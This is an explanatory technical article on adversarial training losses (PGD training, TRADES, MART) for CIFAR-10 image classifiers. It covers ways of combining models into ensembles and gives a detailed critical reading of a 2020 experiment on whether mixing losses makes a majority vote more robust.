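# Diversity of robust training losses and the gain from ensembles in adversarial defence

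## What are robust losses, and how are the models they train combined?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. Adversarial examples are pictures that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. The most successful defence has been adversarial training, in which developers search for harmful alterations during training and teach the network to label the altered pictures correctly. Versions of adversarial training differ mainly in the loss, the number that training tries to make small.

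Networks trained in different ways often get similar scores, but they may fail on different pictures or to different alterations. If so, a group of them (an ensemble, made up of members) might resist attacks that defeat each member alone. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) directly tested this idea in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*. Their experiments, like most in the area, use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

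### Perturbations and robust accuracy

An adversarial perturbation of a picture x with correct label y is a change δ to the pixel values such that F(x + δ) ≠ y, where F is the classifier. Without a limit on δ, the attacker could swap the picture for another one, so any claim about robustness needs a perturbation set S, which contains all the changes the attacker may make. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) first fixed S and then tried to train a network that withstands every change in it.

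The usual choice of S lets each pixel value move up or down by at most ε, independently of the others. On CIFAR-10, ε is typically 8/255, so the attacker can shift each colour channel of a pixel by up to 8 of its 256 brightness levels.

The adversarial risk of F is the probability that some permitted perturbation makes it wrong:

$$R(F) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} \mathbf{1}\{F(x+\delta) \neq y\}\right]$$

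Here **1**{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces holds and 0 otherwise. True robust accuracy is 1 − R(F). S includes the zero perturbation, so a picture that the network misclassifies when unperturbed counts as a failure. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed ordinary ("clean") accuracy.

For a large network, nobody can check every δ in S, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the test pictures that the network still classifies correctly. A failed attack doesn't prove that no harmful perturbation exists, so this count can overestimate the network's robustness on those pictures but can't underestimate it. Much of the dispute about ensembles concerns this possible overestimate.

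### The standard attacks on a single model

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the workhorse. The attacker needs full access to the network, including its gradients, and proceeds as follows:

1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the perturbation set around it.
2. Compute the network's loss on the current picture, and the gradient of that loss with respect to each pixel value. The gradient's sign shows which direction makes the network more wrong.
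3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step α in that direction.
4. Wherever a value has strayed more than ε from the original, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2, typically 10 to 100 times, and perhaps begin again from other random points.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and L for the loss, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)$$

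With ε = 0.031 and α = 0.007, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pixel value that starts at 0.500 and increases in every round reaches 0.528 after four rounds. The fifth round would take it to 0.535, but the projection returns it to 0.531.

The loss has many separate peaks within S, so this search is not guaranteed to find the worst δ. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of a few pictures. The peaks they found lay far apart but had very similar heights, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker using only gradients will not do much better than PGD.

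The usual loss in the search for adversarial examples is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If the network is extremely confident, p_y is so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero and can't guide the search. This is a form of gradient masking, in which the model looks robust because the attack fails. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports that one published CIFAR-10 model kept 79.67% accuracy under an improved PGD attack on cross-entropy, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%, but 40.22% under the paper's full set of attacks. Dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant changes none of its decisions, but it made the plain PGD attack much more effective.

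Three further tools recur in the literature.

The C&W loss, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, replaces cross-entropy in the search for adversarial examples. It is the highest raw score among the wrong classes minus the raw score of the correct class, so it is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the input. It derives from the objectives in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016).

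The FAB attack looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the network's decision boundary, whereas PGD looks for the most damaging perturbation within a fixed size limit.

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks: two self-tuning versions of PGD, FAB, and a gradient-free random search called Square Attack. The model fails on an image if any of the four succeeds.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. This set of attacks became the standard test, and by 2022 the RobustBench leaderboard used it for more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

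### Three robust losses

A robust loss is a training objective that penalises errors on perturbed inputs. Below, p(x) is the class probabilities the network assigns to a clean image x, and p(x̂) is those it assigns to x̂, the perturbed image that an attack finds during training.

**PGD training.** Mądry and colleagues pose training as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

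The inner maximisation is the attack. The outer minimisation adjusts the network's parameters θ so that even the worst perturbation does little harm. In practice the developer takes a batch of training pictures, runs a PGD attack on each and then makes an ordinary training step on the results. With cross-entropy as L, the loss for one picture is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{PGD}} = -\log p_y(\hat{x})$$

The clean picture matters only as the centre of the region that the attack searches. Its own classification doesn't appear.

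**TRADES.** *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits adversarial risk into the sum of two probabilities. Natural error is the probability that the classifier is wrong on the clean picture. Boundary error is the probability that it is right on the clean picture but an allowed perturbation can move the picture across the decision boundary.

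Accuracy on clean inputs and robustness to attack can conflict. In a toy example, the inputs lie on a line, and the correct label alternates from one stretch of length ε to the next. A classifier that follows this pattern makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can make it misclassify any input by moving that input across a border. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no perturbation can change its answer. Its adversarial risk is therefore lower, at 50% against 100%, even though it is useless as a classifier.

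Their loss gives each kind of error its own term:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x), y) + \max_{x' \in x+S} L(f(x), f(x'))/\lambda\right]$$

The multi-class version is usually written with cross-entropy for the clean term and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for the other. KL divergence is a measure of how far one list of probabilities departs from another, and is zero when they match:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{TRADES}} = -\log p_y(x) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x})\right), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

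The clean term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The divergence term rewards predictions that don't change under perturbation, and it doesn't depend on the label y. If a network gives exactly the same wrong output for an image before and after the attack, the divergence penalty is zero.

TRADES also differs from PGD training in that it searches for the perturbed picture that maximises the divergence. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean picture, so the search has to start from a copy with a little random noise added.

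**MART** (misclassification aware adversarial training) grew out of an experiment. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and selected the 13% of training pictures that it misclassified even without an attack, along with an equal number that it classified correctly. When they retrained, leaving the misclassified pictures unperturbed drastically reduced the final robustness, whereas doing the same with the correctly classified ones reduced it only slightly. Adding a divergence penalty helped for both groups, but more for the misclassified pictures.

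The loss they built on this is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{MART}} = \mathrm{BCE}(p(\hat{x}), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x})\right)\left(1 - p_y(x)\right)$$

$$\mathrm{BCE}(p(\hat{x}), y) = -\log p_y(\hat{x}) - \log\left(1 - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(\hat{x})\right)$$

Boosted cross-entropy (BCE) adds a term to the PGD training loss. This term grows with the probability of the most likely wrong class, so it depends on how probability is spread across the wrong classes. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 on the perturbed image. If one wrong class has the remaining 0.6, the added term is 0.92 (with natural logarithms). If the 0.6 is spread evenly over nine wrong classes, the term is only 0.07.

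The factor 1 − p_y(x) scales the divergence by how poorly the network classifies the clean picture. When the network is confident and correct, the factor is close to zero and the penalty nearly vanishes. The perturbed picture x̂ comes from the same search as in PGD training. Wang and colleagues tried removing the factor, the divergence, and both together, and robustness dropped noticeably each time.

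### The three losses on one picture

In this invented example, picture A belongs to the first of three classes. The network assigns probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to the clean picture and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) to the perturbed one, so the attack has turned a confident correct answer into a wrong one. The example uses β = 6 and natural logarithms.

PGD training looks only at the 0.4, and its loss is −log 0.4 = 0.92.

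For TRADES, the clean term is −log 0.8 = 0.22. The divergence is 0.8 log(0.8/0.4) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.1) = 0.394, or 2.36 after multiplying by the weight. The total is 2.58, and the weighted divergence makes up over nine tenths of it.

For MART, the boosted cross-entropy is 0.92 − log(1 − 0.5) = 1.61. Multiplying the weighted divergence of 2.36 by 1 − 0.8 gives 0.47, so the total loss is 2.08.

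A contrasting picture, B, shows what each loss emphasises. The network misclassifies B even before it is perturbed, with outputs of (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) on the clean picture and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) on the perturbed one.

| Loss (β = 6) | A: right when clean, flipped by the attack | B: wrong from the start, hardly moved |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 0.92 | 2.30 |
| TRADES | 0.22 + 2.36 = 2.58 | 1.61 + 0.27 = 1.88 |
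| MART | 1.61 + 0.47 = 2.08 | 3.91 + 0.22 = 4.13 |

PGD training and MART assign a larger loss to B than to A, while TRADES assigns a larger loss to A. MART multiplies the TRADES divergence penalty by one fifth for A and by four fifths for B, which is the shift in emphasis that Wang and colleagues wanted.

This example is simplified in two ways. TRADES would have searched for its own perturbed picture, which would have had somewhat different probabilities. Training also follows the gradient of the loss, so the size of the loss is only a rough guide to how strongly a picture affects the network.

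### The weight beta

Zhang and colleagues write the weight on the divergence term as 1/λ, Wang and colleagues as λ, and Devvrit and colleagues as β. A larger weight makes the network more stable under perturbation but worse in other respects. With β = 1 instead of 6, the TRADES loss would be 0.62 for picture A and 1.65 for picture B, so the larger loss moves from A to B. Two networks trained with TRADES at different weights therefore have, in effect, somewhat different losses.

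The weight β has a large effect on accuracy for TRADES. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a range of values of β and tested it with a 20-step PGD attack. Clean accuracy was 91.31% and robust accuracy 26.53% at β = 0.1, compared with 87.01% and 44.68% at β = 1, and 81.72% and 50.64% at β = 5. Most of the gain in robustness came between β = 0.1 and β = 1, but clean accuracy kept falling as β rose to 5. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, the same range of β changed clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

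MART's robustness varies less with its weight than that of TRADES, as Wang and colleagues found when they varied the weight from 0.5 to 50. The single models of Devvrit and colleagues fit this pattern. Between β = 1 and β = 6, their TRADES models gained about 3.6 points under a C&W attack, while their MART models gained 0.3. This seems to follow from the formula, since MART's boosted cross-entropy penalises errors on the perturbed image whatever the weight, while in TRADES only the term weighted by β encourages robustness.

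Wang and colleagues also compared the three losses on one larger architecture, WideResNet-34-10, with ε = 8/255. These are the best checkpoints from each training run:

| Loss | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD attack | PGD search on the C&W loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.30% | 52.68% | 50.73% |
| TRADES | 84.22% | 56.40% | 51.98% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 54.58% |

MART comes out ahead in a comparison by its own inventors. It beats PGD training by 5.9 points under the cross-entropy attack, but by only 3.9 under an attack that uses the C&W loss. TRADES's advantage over PGD training falls from 3.7 points to 1.3 with the same change of attack. Some of the apparent gain in robustness is therefore resistance to the cross-entropy attack specifically.

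### Three ways to combine members

Suppose an ensemble has n trained members. For a picture x, member i outputs a list of raw class scores, called logits and written f_i(x), which a further step converts into probabilities. The member's predicted class, F_i(x), is the one with the highest score.

A logit-summed ensemble adds the scores and picks the class with the highest total:

$$F_{\mathrm{sum}}(x) = \arg\max_c \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)_c$$

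A majority vote discards the scores and counts predictions:

$$F_{\mathrm{vote}}(x) = \arg\max_c \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{F_i(x) = c\}$$

With three members and ten classes all three may disagree. Devvrit and colleagues settle such ties by taking one member's prediction at random.

A randomised ensemble draws one member afresh for each prediction, member i with probability q_i, and returns that member's answer:

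$$F_{\mathrm{rand}}(x) = F_i(x) \quad \text{with probability } q_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i = 1$$

The attacker may know all the members and their probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. The natural measure of robustness on an image is then the lowest chance of a correct answer under any perturbation in S, min over δ in S of Σ q_i **1**{F_i(x + δ) = y}. Randomness also complicates testing because the gradient changes from one query to the next. For randomised defences, Croce and Hein average 20 gradient computations at each attack step.

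The rules can disagree on the same picture. In a two-class problem with three members, the correct class might lead by 1 in two members' logits and trail by 3 in the third's. The margins then sum to −1, so the logit-summed ensemble is wrong, while the vote is right and an even random draw is right two times in three. If the correct class instead trails by 0.5 in two members and leads by 3 in the third, the sum is right and the vote is wrong. In experiments, how much this matters for robust accuracy depends heavily on how equal the members are.

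### Why members have to err differently

Under any of these rules, three copies of one network make the same combined prediction as a single copy, so any perturbation that fools one fools the ensemble. An ensemble can improve on its members only if their failures differ in some cases, and they can differ in two ways.

Ensemble members may be vulnerable on different pictures, or on the same picture but to different perturbations. Two members are separately vulnerable on a picture if the attacker can break each of them, possibly with a different δ for each. They are jointly vulnerable if the same δ breaks both, which is a stricter condition. Joint vulnerability is the one that matters, because the attacker has to submit a single picture to the whole ensemble. If V_i(x) is the set of perturbations in S that break member i on picture x, then members i and j are separately vulnerable when V_i(x)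 and V_j(x) are both non-empty, and jointly vulnerable when the two sets overlap.

To defeat a majority vote of three, the attacker must find a δ that breaks at least two members at once. If no two of the sets V_1(x), V_2(x) and V_3(x) overlap, no δ defeats the vote on that picture, even if each member can be broken separately. Choosing one member uniformly at random is less robust in this case, because the attacker can break one member and succeed a third of the time. A logit sum can also fail here, since one badly wrong member can outweigh two that are right.

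At the error rates in question, it doesn't help much by itself that members are vulnerable on different pictures. Suppose each of three members is breakable on half of the test pictures, about the level of good CIFAR-10 models in 2020, and these halves are statistically independent. Then at least two members are breakable on 3 × 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.5 of the pictures, the same as for a single member. If each member is breakable on 45% of the pictures, at least two are breakable on 42.5%, a gain of 2.5 points. Real members probably do worse than independence, because some pictures are hard for every network. So a substantial gain from voting would have to come mostly from pictures on which the members are separately but not jointly vulnerable.

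Developers can try to produce such members in several ways. The simplest is a same-loss ensemble, whose members share one robust loss and differ only in the random numbers their training starts from. A mixed-loss ensemble uses a different robust loss for each member. Developers hope that losses which weigh pictures like A and B so differently will also put the members' decision boundaries in different places, leaving the members vulnerable to different perturbations. The formulas don't guarantee this, because all three losses push the boundary away from the same training pictures, within the same perturbation set.

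## Do models trained with PGD, TRADES and MART make complementary errors?

We can't tell from the loss formulas whether the models make complementary errors. We have to train the models and attack them together, as Devvrit and colleagues did in a November 2020 preprint. They claim that a majority vote is more robust than each of its members "if the loss is diverse enough", because networks trained with different losses learn different decision boundaries.

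### The swap experiment

Devvrit and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers from scratch with PGD training, TRADES and MART, using β = 6 for TRADES and MART unless they say otherwise. They began with a majority vote of three TRADES models that differed only in random initialisation. They then replaced one TRADES model with a PGD-trained one, and later a second with a MART one, leaving one model per loss. The number of members, the voting rule and the data stayed the same. They repeated each ensemble experiment two to four times and report the means.

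Their strongest attack targets one ensemble member at a time. At each step, the attacker slightly changes the image to work against whichever member is least confident in the correct label among those that still predict it. The steps come from a shortened AutoAttack that keeps the two self-tuning PGD attacks and drops FAB and Square Attack, which had added only one further success on a random sample of 1,000 images.

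| Majority vote of | Members' robust accuracy alone | Vote | Gain over best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, TRADES, TRADES | 54.08%, 54.08%, 54.08% | 54.90% | 0.82 |
| TRADES, TRADES, PGD training | 54.08%, 54.08%, 46.94% | 56.03% | 1.95 |
| PGD training, MART, TRADES | 46.94%, 54.86%, 54.08% | 57.32% | 2.46 |

Three TRADES models together are barely better than one. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) reports a similar result for networks whose robustness can be proved. Voting among three such networks, all trained the same way, did about as well as the best single one, which the paper attributes to "almost no diversity".

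The mixed-loss ensemble beats the same-loss one by 2.4 points. This is a modest gain for three times the computation, but the argument for mixing losses depends on this comparison.

### Why a weak member is good evidence

The vote improved by 1.1 points when the PGD-trained model replaced a TRADES model that was 7.1 points stronger, so the new member's individual strength does not explain the gain.

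To see what this implies, let J_12 be the set of pictures on which members 1 and 2 are jointly vulnerable, and likewise for the other pairs. Leaving aside three-way ties, the attacker can defeat the vote on exactly these pictures:

$$B = J_{12} \cup J_{13} \cup J_{23}$$

Suppose members 1 and 2 are the TRADES models that stay. Replacing member 3 doesn't affect J_12, so any reduction in B must come from J_13 and J_23. When targeting a single model, the attacker could break the PGD-trained model on 53.1% of the pictures, against 45.9% for a TRADES model. Yet B fell from 45.1% of the pictures to 44.0%. So the PGD-trained model is easier to break, but the perturbations that break it are less likely to also break a TRADES model.

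The gain might come merely from members being vulnerable on different pictures. The following estimates assume, for now, that whenever two members are both breakable on a picture, one perturbation breaks both. If the breakable pictures are also nested, so that a weaker member fails wherever a stronger one does, the vote is exactly as robust as its middle member, which is 54.08% robust in all three ensembles in the table. If the breakable pictures are instead statistically independent, the vote's robustness is 56.1% with three TRADES models, 52.6% with two TRADES models and a PGD-trained one, and 53.0% with one model trained with each loss.

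*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that a vote's failure probability falls exponentially as independent members are added. But extra independent members only help if they fail less than half the time, and the PGD-trained model fails more often than that. If the models failed independently, the first swap should have caused a 3.5-point drop.

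Real networks are probably closer to the nested case. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) trains two architectures with PGD and ranks 500 training pictures by each network's loss under attack. The rankings had a Kendall coefficient of 0.78, where 1 means identical order, so largely the same pictures were hard for both networks.

The same-loss vote of 54.90% lies between the two benchmarks. The mixed votes exceed both benchmarks, by about 2 points for the first swap and 3.2 points for the ensemble with all three losses. If the measurements are right, there are images on which an attack can fool either of two members but not both at once, and most of a substantial gain from voting has to come from such images.

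There are other possible explanations for the gain.

- The attacker may simply search less well against a mixed ensemble, in which case part of the gain is an unfinished attack. The ranking did hold under most of the other strong attacks that Devvrit and colleagues tried, but not under RayS, a search that uses only the predicted labels.
- PGD training tends to give better clean accuracy than TRADES (87.30% against 84.22% in Wang and colleagues' comparison). A more accurate third member can sometimes rescue a picture that one TRADES model gets wrong even without an attack. Some of the gain could therefore be ordinary accuracy. Devvrit and colleagues give no clean accuracies for their ensembles.
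- Something other than the loss may distinguish the PGD-trained model. Devvrit and colleagues mention relying on published training code for the defences in a related experiment, and if they did so here, learning rates and stopping points may have changed along with the loss.

Another comparison of the three losses gives the third possibility some support. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) tests them on CIFAR-10 in one shared set-up, with early stopping (ending training before robustness starts to decline). TRADES consistently beat PGD training, but MART did not. In the swap experiment, MART is the best of the three and PGD training is far behind, so the ranking depends on the training set-up. For example, a PGD-trained network that trained for too long might be less robust than it could have been and also make unusual errors,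 and in the swap experiment this would look like an effect of its loss.

### The other combinations

Devvrit and colleagues tested five more combinations, but only with five weaker attacks. The table gives each combination's lowest accuracy under any single attack. This can give a higher accuracy than AutoAttack's rule, which counts an image as correct only if the ensemble classifies it correctly under every attack.

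| Majority vote of | Lowest accuracy under five weaker attacks |
|---|---|
| PGD training × 3 | 54.15% |
| MART × 3 | 57.00% |
| TRADES × 3 | 57.14% |
| MART × 2, TRADES | 57.47% |
| MART × 2, PGD training | 57.69% |
| TRADES × 2, MART | 57.74% |
| TRADES × 2, PGD training | 58.20% |
| PGD training, MART, TRADES | 59.63% |

In ensembles that began as three TRADES or three MART models, swapping models to make the mix of losses more diverse raised accuracy in 39 of 40 comparisons (eight swaps, each tested under five attacks). Devvrit and colleagues say that every swap helped under all five attacks, but there was one exception. Replacing a MART model with a TRADES model in an ensemble of two MART models and one PGD-trained model lowered accuracy by 2.1 points under a PGD attack on the summed logits.

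The gains are uneven, however. Replacing one of three TRADES models with a MART model added 0.6 points, and replacing one of three MART models with a TRADES model added 0.47. These gains are small, perhaps because the two losses are similar, as both include a divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions. Bringing in a PGD-trained model instead added 1.06 points to the TRADES trio and 0.69 to the MART trio. The largest gains, between 1.4 and 2.2 points, came from adding the third loss to ensembles that already used the other two.

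Three of the eight ensembles were also tested against the strongest attack. Each scored 2.2 to 2.3 points lower than in this table, so the gaps between them hardly changed.

The trio of PGD-trained models has the lowest score, but a single PGD-trained model scored only 49.1% under comparable weak attacks, so voting added about 5 points. Voting added 3.2 points for the TRADES trio and 2.9 for the MART trio. By this measure, the PGD trio gained the most from voting, even though its members were all trained with the same loss.

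PGD-trained models may differ from TRADES models because the losses differ, or because PGD-trained models differ from all the other models, including one another. Consistent with the second explanation, perturbations computed on two PGD-trained models point in less similar directions than those computed on two TRADES models. Ensembles of two PGD-trained models with either one TRADES model or one MART model would help to distinguish the explanations, but these are the two of the ten possible trios that Devvrit and colleagues don't report.

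### Changing only the weight beta

If variety in the loss is what helps, it should help a little to vary the weight β within one loss. Devvrit and colleagues kept two TRADES models at β = 6 and trained the third at 4, 2 or 1, then did the same with MART. They report a consistent improvement as the third model's β falls, even though that model becomes less robust. Their table of these results leaves out the natural baseline of three models at β = 6, which appears in a separate table of theirs. With the baseline put back, the figures under the five weaker attacks are:

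| β of the third model | TRADES: third model alone | TRADES: vote | MART: third model alone | MART: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (baseline) | 53.97% | 57.14% | 54.13% | 57.00% |
| 4 | 53.30% | 56.89% | 54.31% | 56.94% |
| 2 | 52.09% | 57.17% | 53.80% | 57.40% |
| 1 | 50.06% | 57.55% | 53.38% | 57.55% |

At β = 4 both votes are slightly worse than their baselines, by 0.25 points for TRADES and 0.06 for MART. At β = 2 TRADES is level with its baseline. Both losses gain only at β = 1, by 0.41 points for TRADES and 0.55 for MART. Differences this small could easily be noise. At β = 1 the votes beat their baselines under each of the five attacks, which is somewhat reassuring, but the five tests used the same trained models and so are not independent.

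The TRADES model at β = 1 is also a good control for the swap experiment because, alone, it is about as weak as the PGD-trained model (50.06% against 49.1%). As the third member beside two standard TRADES models, the low-β model brings the vote to 57.55% and the PGD-trained model brings it to 58.20%. So of the 1.06 points that the PGD-trained model adds, about 0.4 could be gained by lowering β, and about 0.65 seem to need a different training method. For MART the corresponding split is 0.55 and 0.14 points, but this comparison is less clean because the low-β model is much stronger than the PGD-trained one.

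### Noise, attack radius and missing figures

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so an accuracy near 55% has a standard error of about half a point. Comparisons between two ensembles on the same images are more precise, because on most images both ensembles are right or both are wrong. If exactly one of them is right on one image in ten, the standard error of their difference is about 0.3 points. At that level of precision, the 2.4-point gap between the mixed-loss and same-loss ensembles is too large to be explained by sampling error, and the 1.1-point gap from the first swap probably is too. Sampling error can't be clearly ruled out for any of the β results.

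Variation between training runs is harder to judge. Devvrit and colleagues publish neither error bars nor individual run results for the swap experiment, and one unlucky run could noticeably shift a mean of two. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) finds that TRADES training sometimes produces a model that looks more robust than it is, and advises against fully trusting plain TRADES as a baseline. Such a run would probably inflate the measured robustness of the all-TRADES ensemble most, making the benefit of mixing look smaller than it is.

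The attack radius is ambiguous. Devvrit and colleagues report their main results for perturbations of up to 8/255, or 0.0314, but their attack settings list ε = 0.03, which is 7.65/255. The accuracy of Wang and colleagues' TRADES model fell from 84.22% on clean images to 51.98% at 8/255, or roughly 4 points per level (1/255). At that rate, the missing 0.35 of a level would make a difference of about 1.4 points.

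The published accuracies may be a little high, judging by a public leaderboard. Devvrit and colleagues measured 57.6% for TRADES-AWP, a TRADES variant that also perturbs the network's weights during training. But they also note that the best public CIFAR-10 model trained without extra data had only 56.17% on AutoAttack's leaderboard at the time. A smaller radius, a milder attack or a better-trained network could explain the gap. If every ensemble faced the same smaller radius, their ranking should still hold, although the absolute accuracies would not.

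The single models trained with TRADES and MART score 54.08% and 54.86% under the shortened AutoAttack, identical to the second decimal to their scores under the much weaker C&W attack. The PGD-trained model lost 2.3 points between the two attacks, so it would be strange if the other two lost nothing. Devvrit and colleagues may have carried over the C&W numbers. If so, the true single-model scores are probably lower, and the vote's gain over its best member is larger than the 2.46 points in the first table. Comparisons between ensembles don't depend on these figures.

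The most useful addition would be a list of the pictures each model fails on, alone and together with each other model. Readers could then count these failures directly instead of inferring them from totals, as above. Devvrit and colleagues recorded how the individual models fared when they attacked an ensemble that sums logits, but that attack mainly exploited the PGD-trained model's influence on the sum. They also don't state the network architecture, so readers can't tell whether the result comes from large or small networks.

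### No repeat of the experiment

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the swap experiment, whether with newer robust losses, other architectures such as vision transformers, or a dataset other than CIFAR-10. The evidence that models trained with different robust losses make complementary errors in a vote therefore still rests on one set of models from 2020.

Related tests give reasons for caution. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) covers five architectures and four datasets, but it mainly tests randomised ensembles whose second member learns from attacks on the first. The apparent gains of these ensembles vanished under a better attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations computed on one adversarially trained network transfer very well to others. They cut the accuracy of adversarially trained targets to 13.16% on average,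 compared with 26.58% for targets with ordinary training. The paper attributes this to adversarial training giving networks similar features and hence a shared vulnerability.

This is evidence against complementary errors, but it doesn't contradict the swap result outright. The attackers here had a budget of ε = 16, twice the usual 8, and a larger budget makes two members' sets of harmful perturbations more likely to overlap. The vote in the swap experiment also gained only a few points, so its members could still share much of their vulnerability.

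### Comparison with ordinary training

The evidence that different training methods produce different errors is much broader for networks without adversarial training. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, studied 82 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their main analysis compared ResNet-50, a standard network, with others of similar accuracy (74% to 78%), grouped by how their training differed. They measured error inconsistency, the share of test pictures that exactly one model of a pair classifies correctly. They also combined each pair into an ensemble by averaging the logits after adjusting each model's confidence.

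| What differs from the standard ResNet-50 | Error inconsistency | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation only | 0.085 | 77.31% |
| Settings such as learning rate or regularisation | 0.085–0.113 | 76.70–77.53% |
| Architecture | 0.103–0.147 | 77.45–79.65% |
| Training objective, same data | 0.125–0.128 | 77.93–78.35% |
| Training data | 0.125–0.230 | 79.73–83.42% |

Two models with 76% accuracy and independent errors would have an error inconsistency of about 0.36, so the errors of even the most dissimilar pair are far from independent. Within the observed range, pairs whose training differs more make less correlated errors and form better ensembles, which agrees with the direction of the result in the swap experiment.

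The details are less encouraging for robust losses. Only two models used a new objective on the same data, which is the case closest to robust losses. SimCLR first learns to recognise altered copies of the same picture, and a small transformer learns from another network's outputs. Some networks with the ordinary objective and a new architecture differ from ResNet-50 at least as much as these two do. The big gains came with new training data, whereas PGD training, TRADES and MART all learned from the same CIFAR-10 pictures. Their objectives are also much more alike than those of SimCLR and ordinary classification.

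Experiments with label smoothing closely parallel the β experiment. Label smoothing is a setting in the ordinary loss that moves part of the target probability from the correct class to the others. At a strength of 0.5, it made the pair's errors more different, raising error inconsistency from 0.085 to 0.103, but the pair's accuracy was 77.26%, no better than the 77.31% from a new random start.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also found that weak members can improve an ensemble. A version of CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, had only 63.3% accuracy, but combining it with a ResNet-50 at 76.2% gave an ensemble accuracy of 77.7%. That was slightly higher than the accuracy from adding a second, similarly accurate ResNet-50 instead. The gain resembles the one from the PGD-trained model, although CLIP was trained on its own large dataset.

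Error inconsistency describes mistakes on unaltered images. Two networks could err on different clean images and still be fooled by the same perturbations. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured shared perturbations on MNIST digits. They counted how many distinct perturbations an attacker needs to break a given share of a pool of models, counting a model as broken if at least one perturbation fools it. Models in the first pool differed only in random initialisation, those in the second also differed in training data and settings, and those in the third differed in architecture as well. Breaking the third pool took substantially more perturbations than breaking either of the others, and this remained true as the permitted perturbation size increased.

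In a second experiment, they fine-tuned 20 models from the most varied pool on labels from a single teacher network. The number of perturbations needed to break 85% of the models fell substantially, while the attacker's success against individual models hardly changed. So joint vulnerability can change without a matching change in individual robustness, which the swap experiment also requires. However, none of these MNIST models were adversarially trained, and much of the variety in the most varied pool came from architecture, not the loss.

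## Why does the rule that combines the members matter?

The swap experiment used majority votes throughout, but Devvrit and colleagues first tried summing the members' logits. With one PGD-trained, one TRADES and one MART model, the logit sum had a robust accuracy of 51.9%, lower than that of the TRADES or the MART model alone. A vote among the same three kinds of model reached 57.32%. With three TRADES models, however, the sum beats the vote.

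| Members | Best member alone | Logit sum | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, MART, TRADES | 54.86% | 51.9% | 57.32% |
| TRADES × 3 | 54.08% | 56.4% | 54.90% |
| MART × 3 | 54.86% | 55.7% | not reported |

Moving from the sum to the vote gains 5.4 points for the mixed-loss ensemble and loses 1.5 for the TRADES ensemble.

### How one member outweighed two

To find out why the mixed sum did so badly, Devvrit and colleagues ran each member separately on the perturbed images they had built to attack the sum.

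| Member | Accuracy under a direct attack | Accuracy on pictures built against the sum |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 46.94% | 48.8% |
| TRADES | 54.08% | 65.5% |
| MART | 54.86% | 66.8% |

The attack on the sum hurt the PGD-trained model almost as much as a direct attack would have, but it hurt the other two 11 to 12 points less. So the attack on the ensemble was largely an attack on its weakest member, whose logits then pulled the total towards the wrong class.

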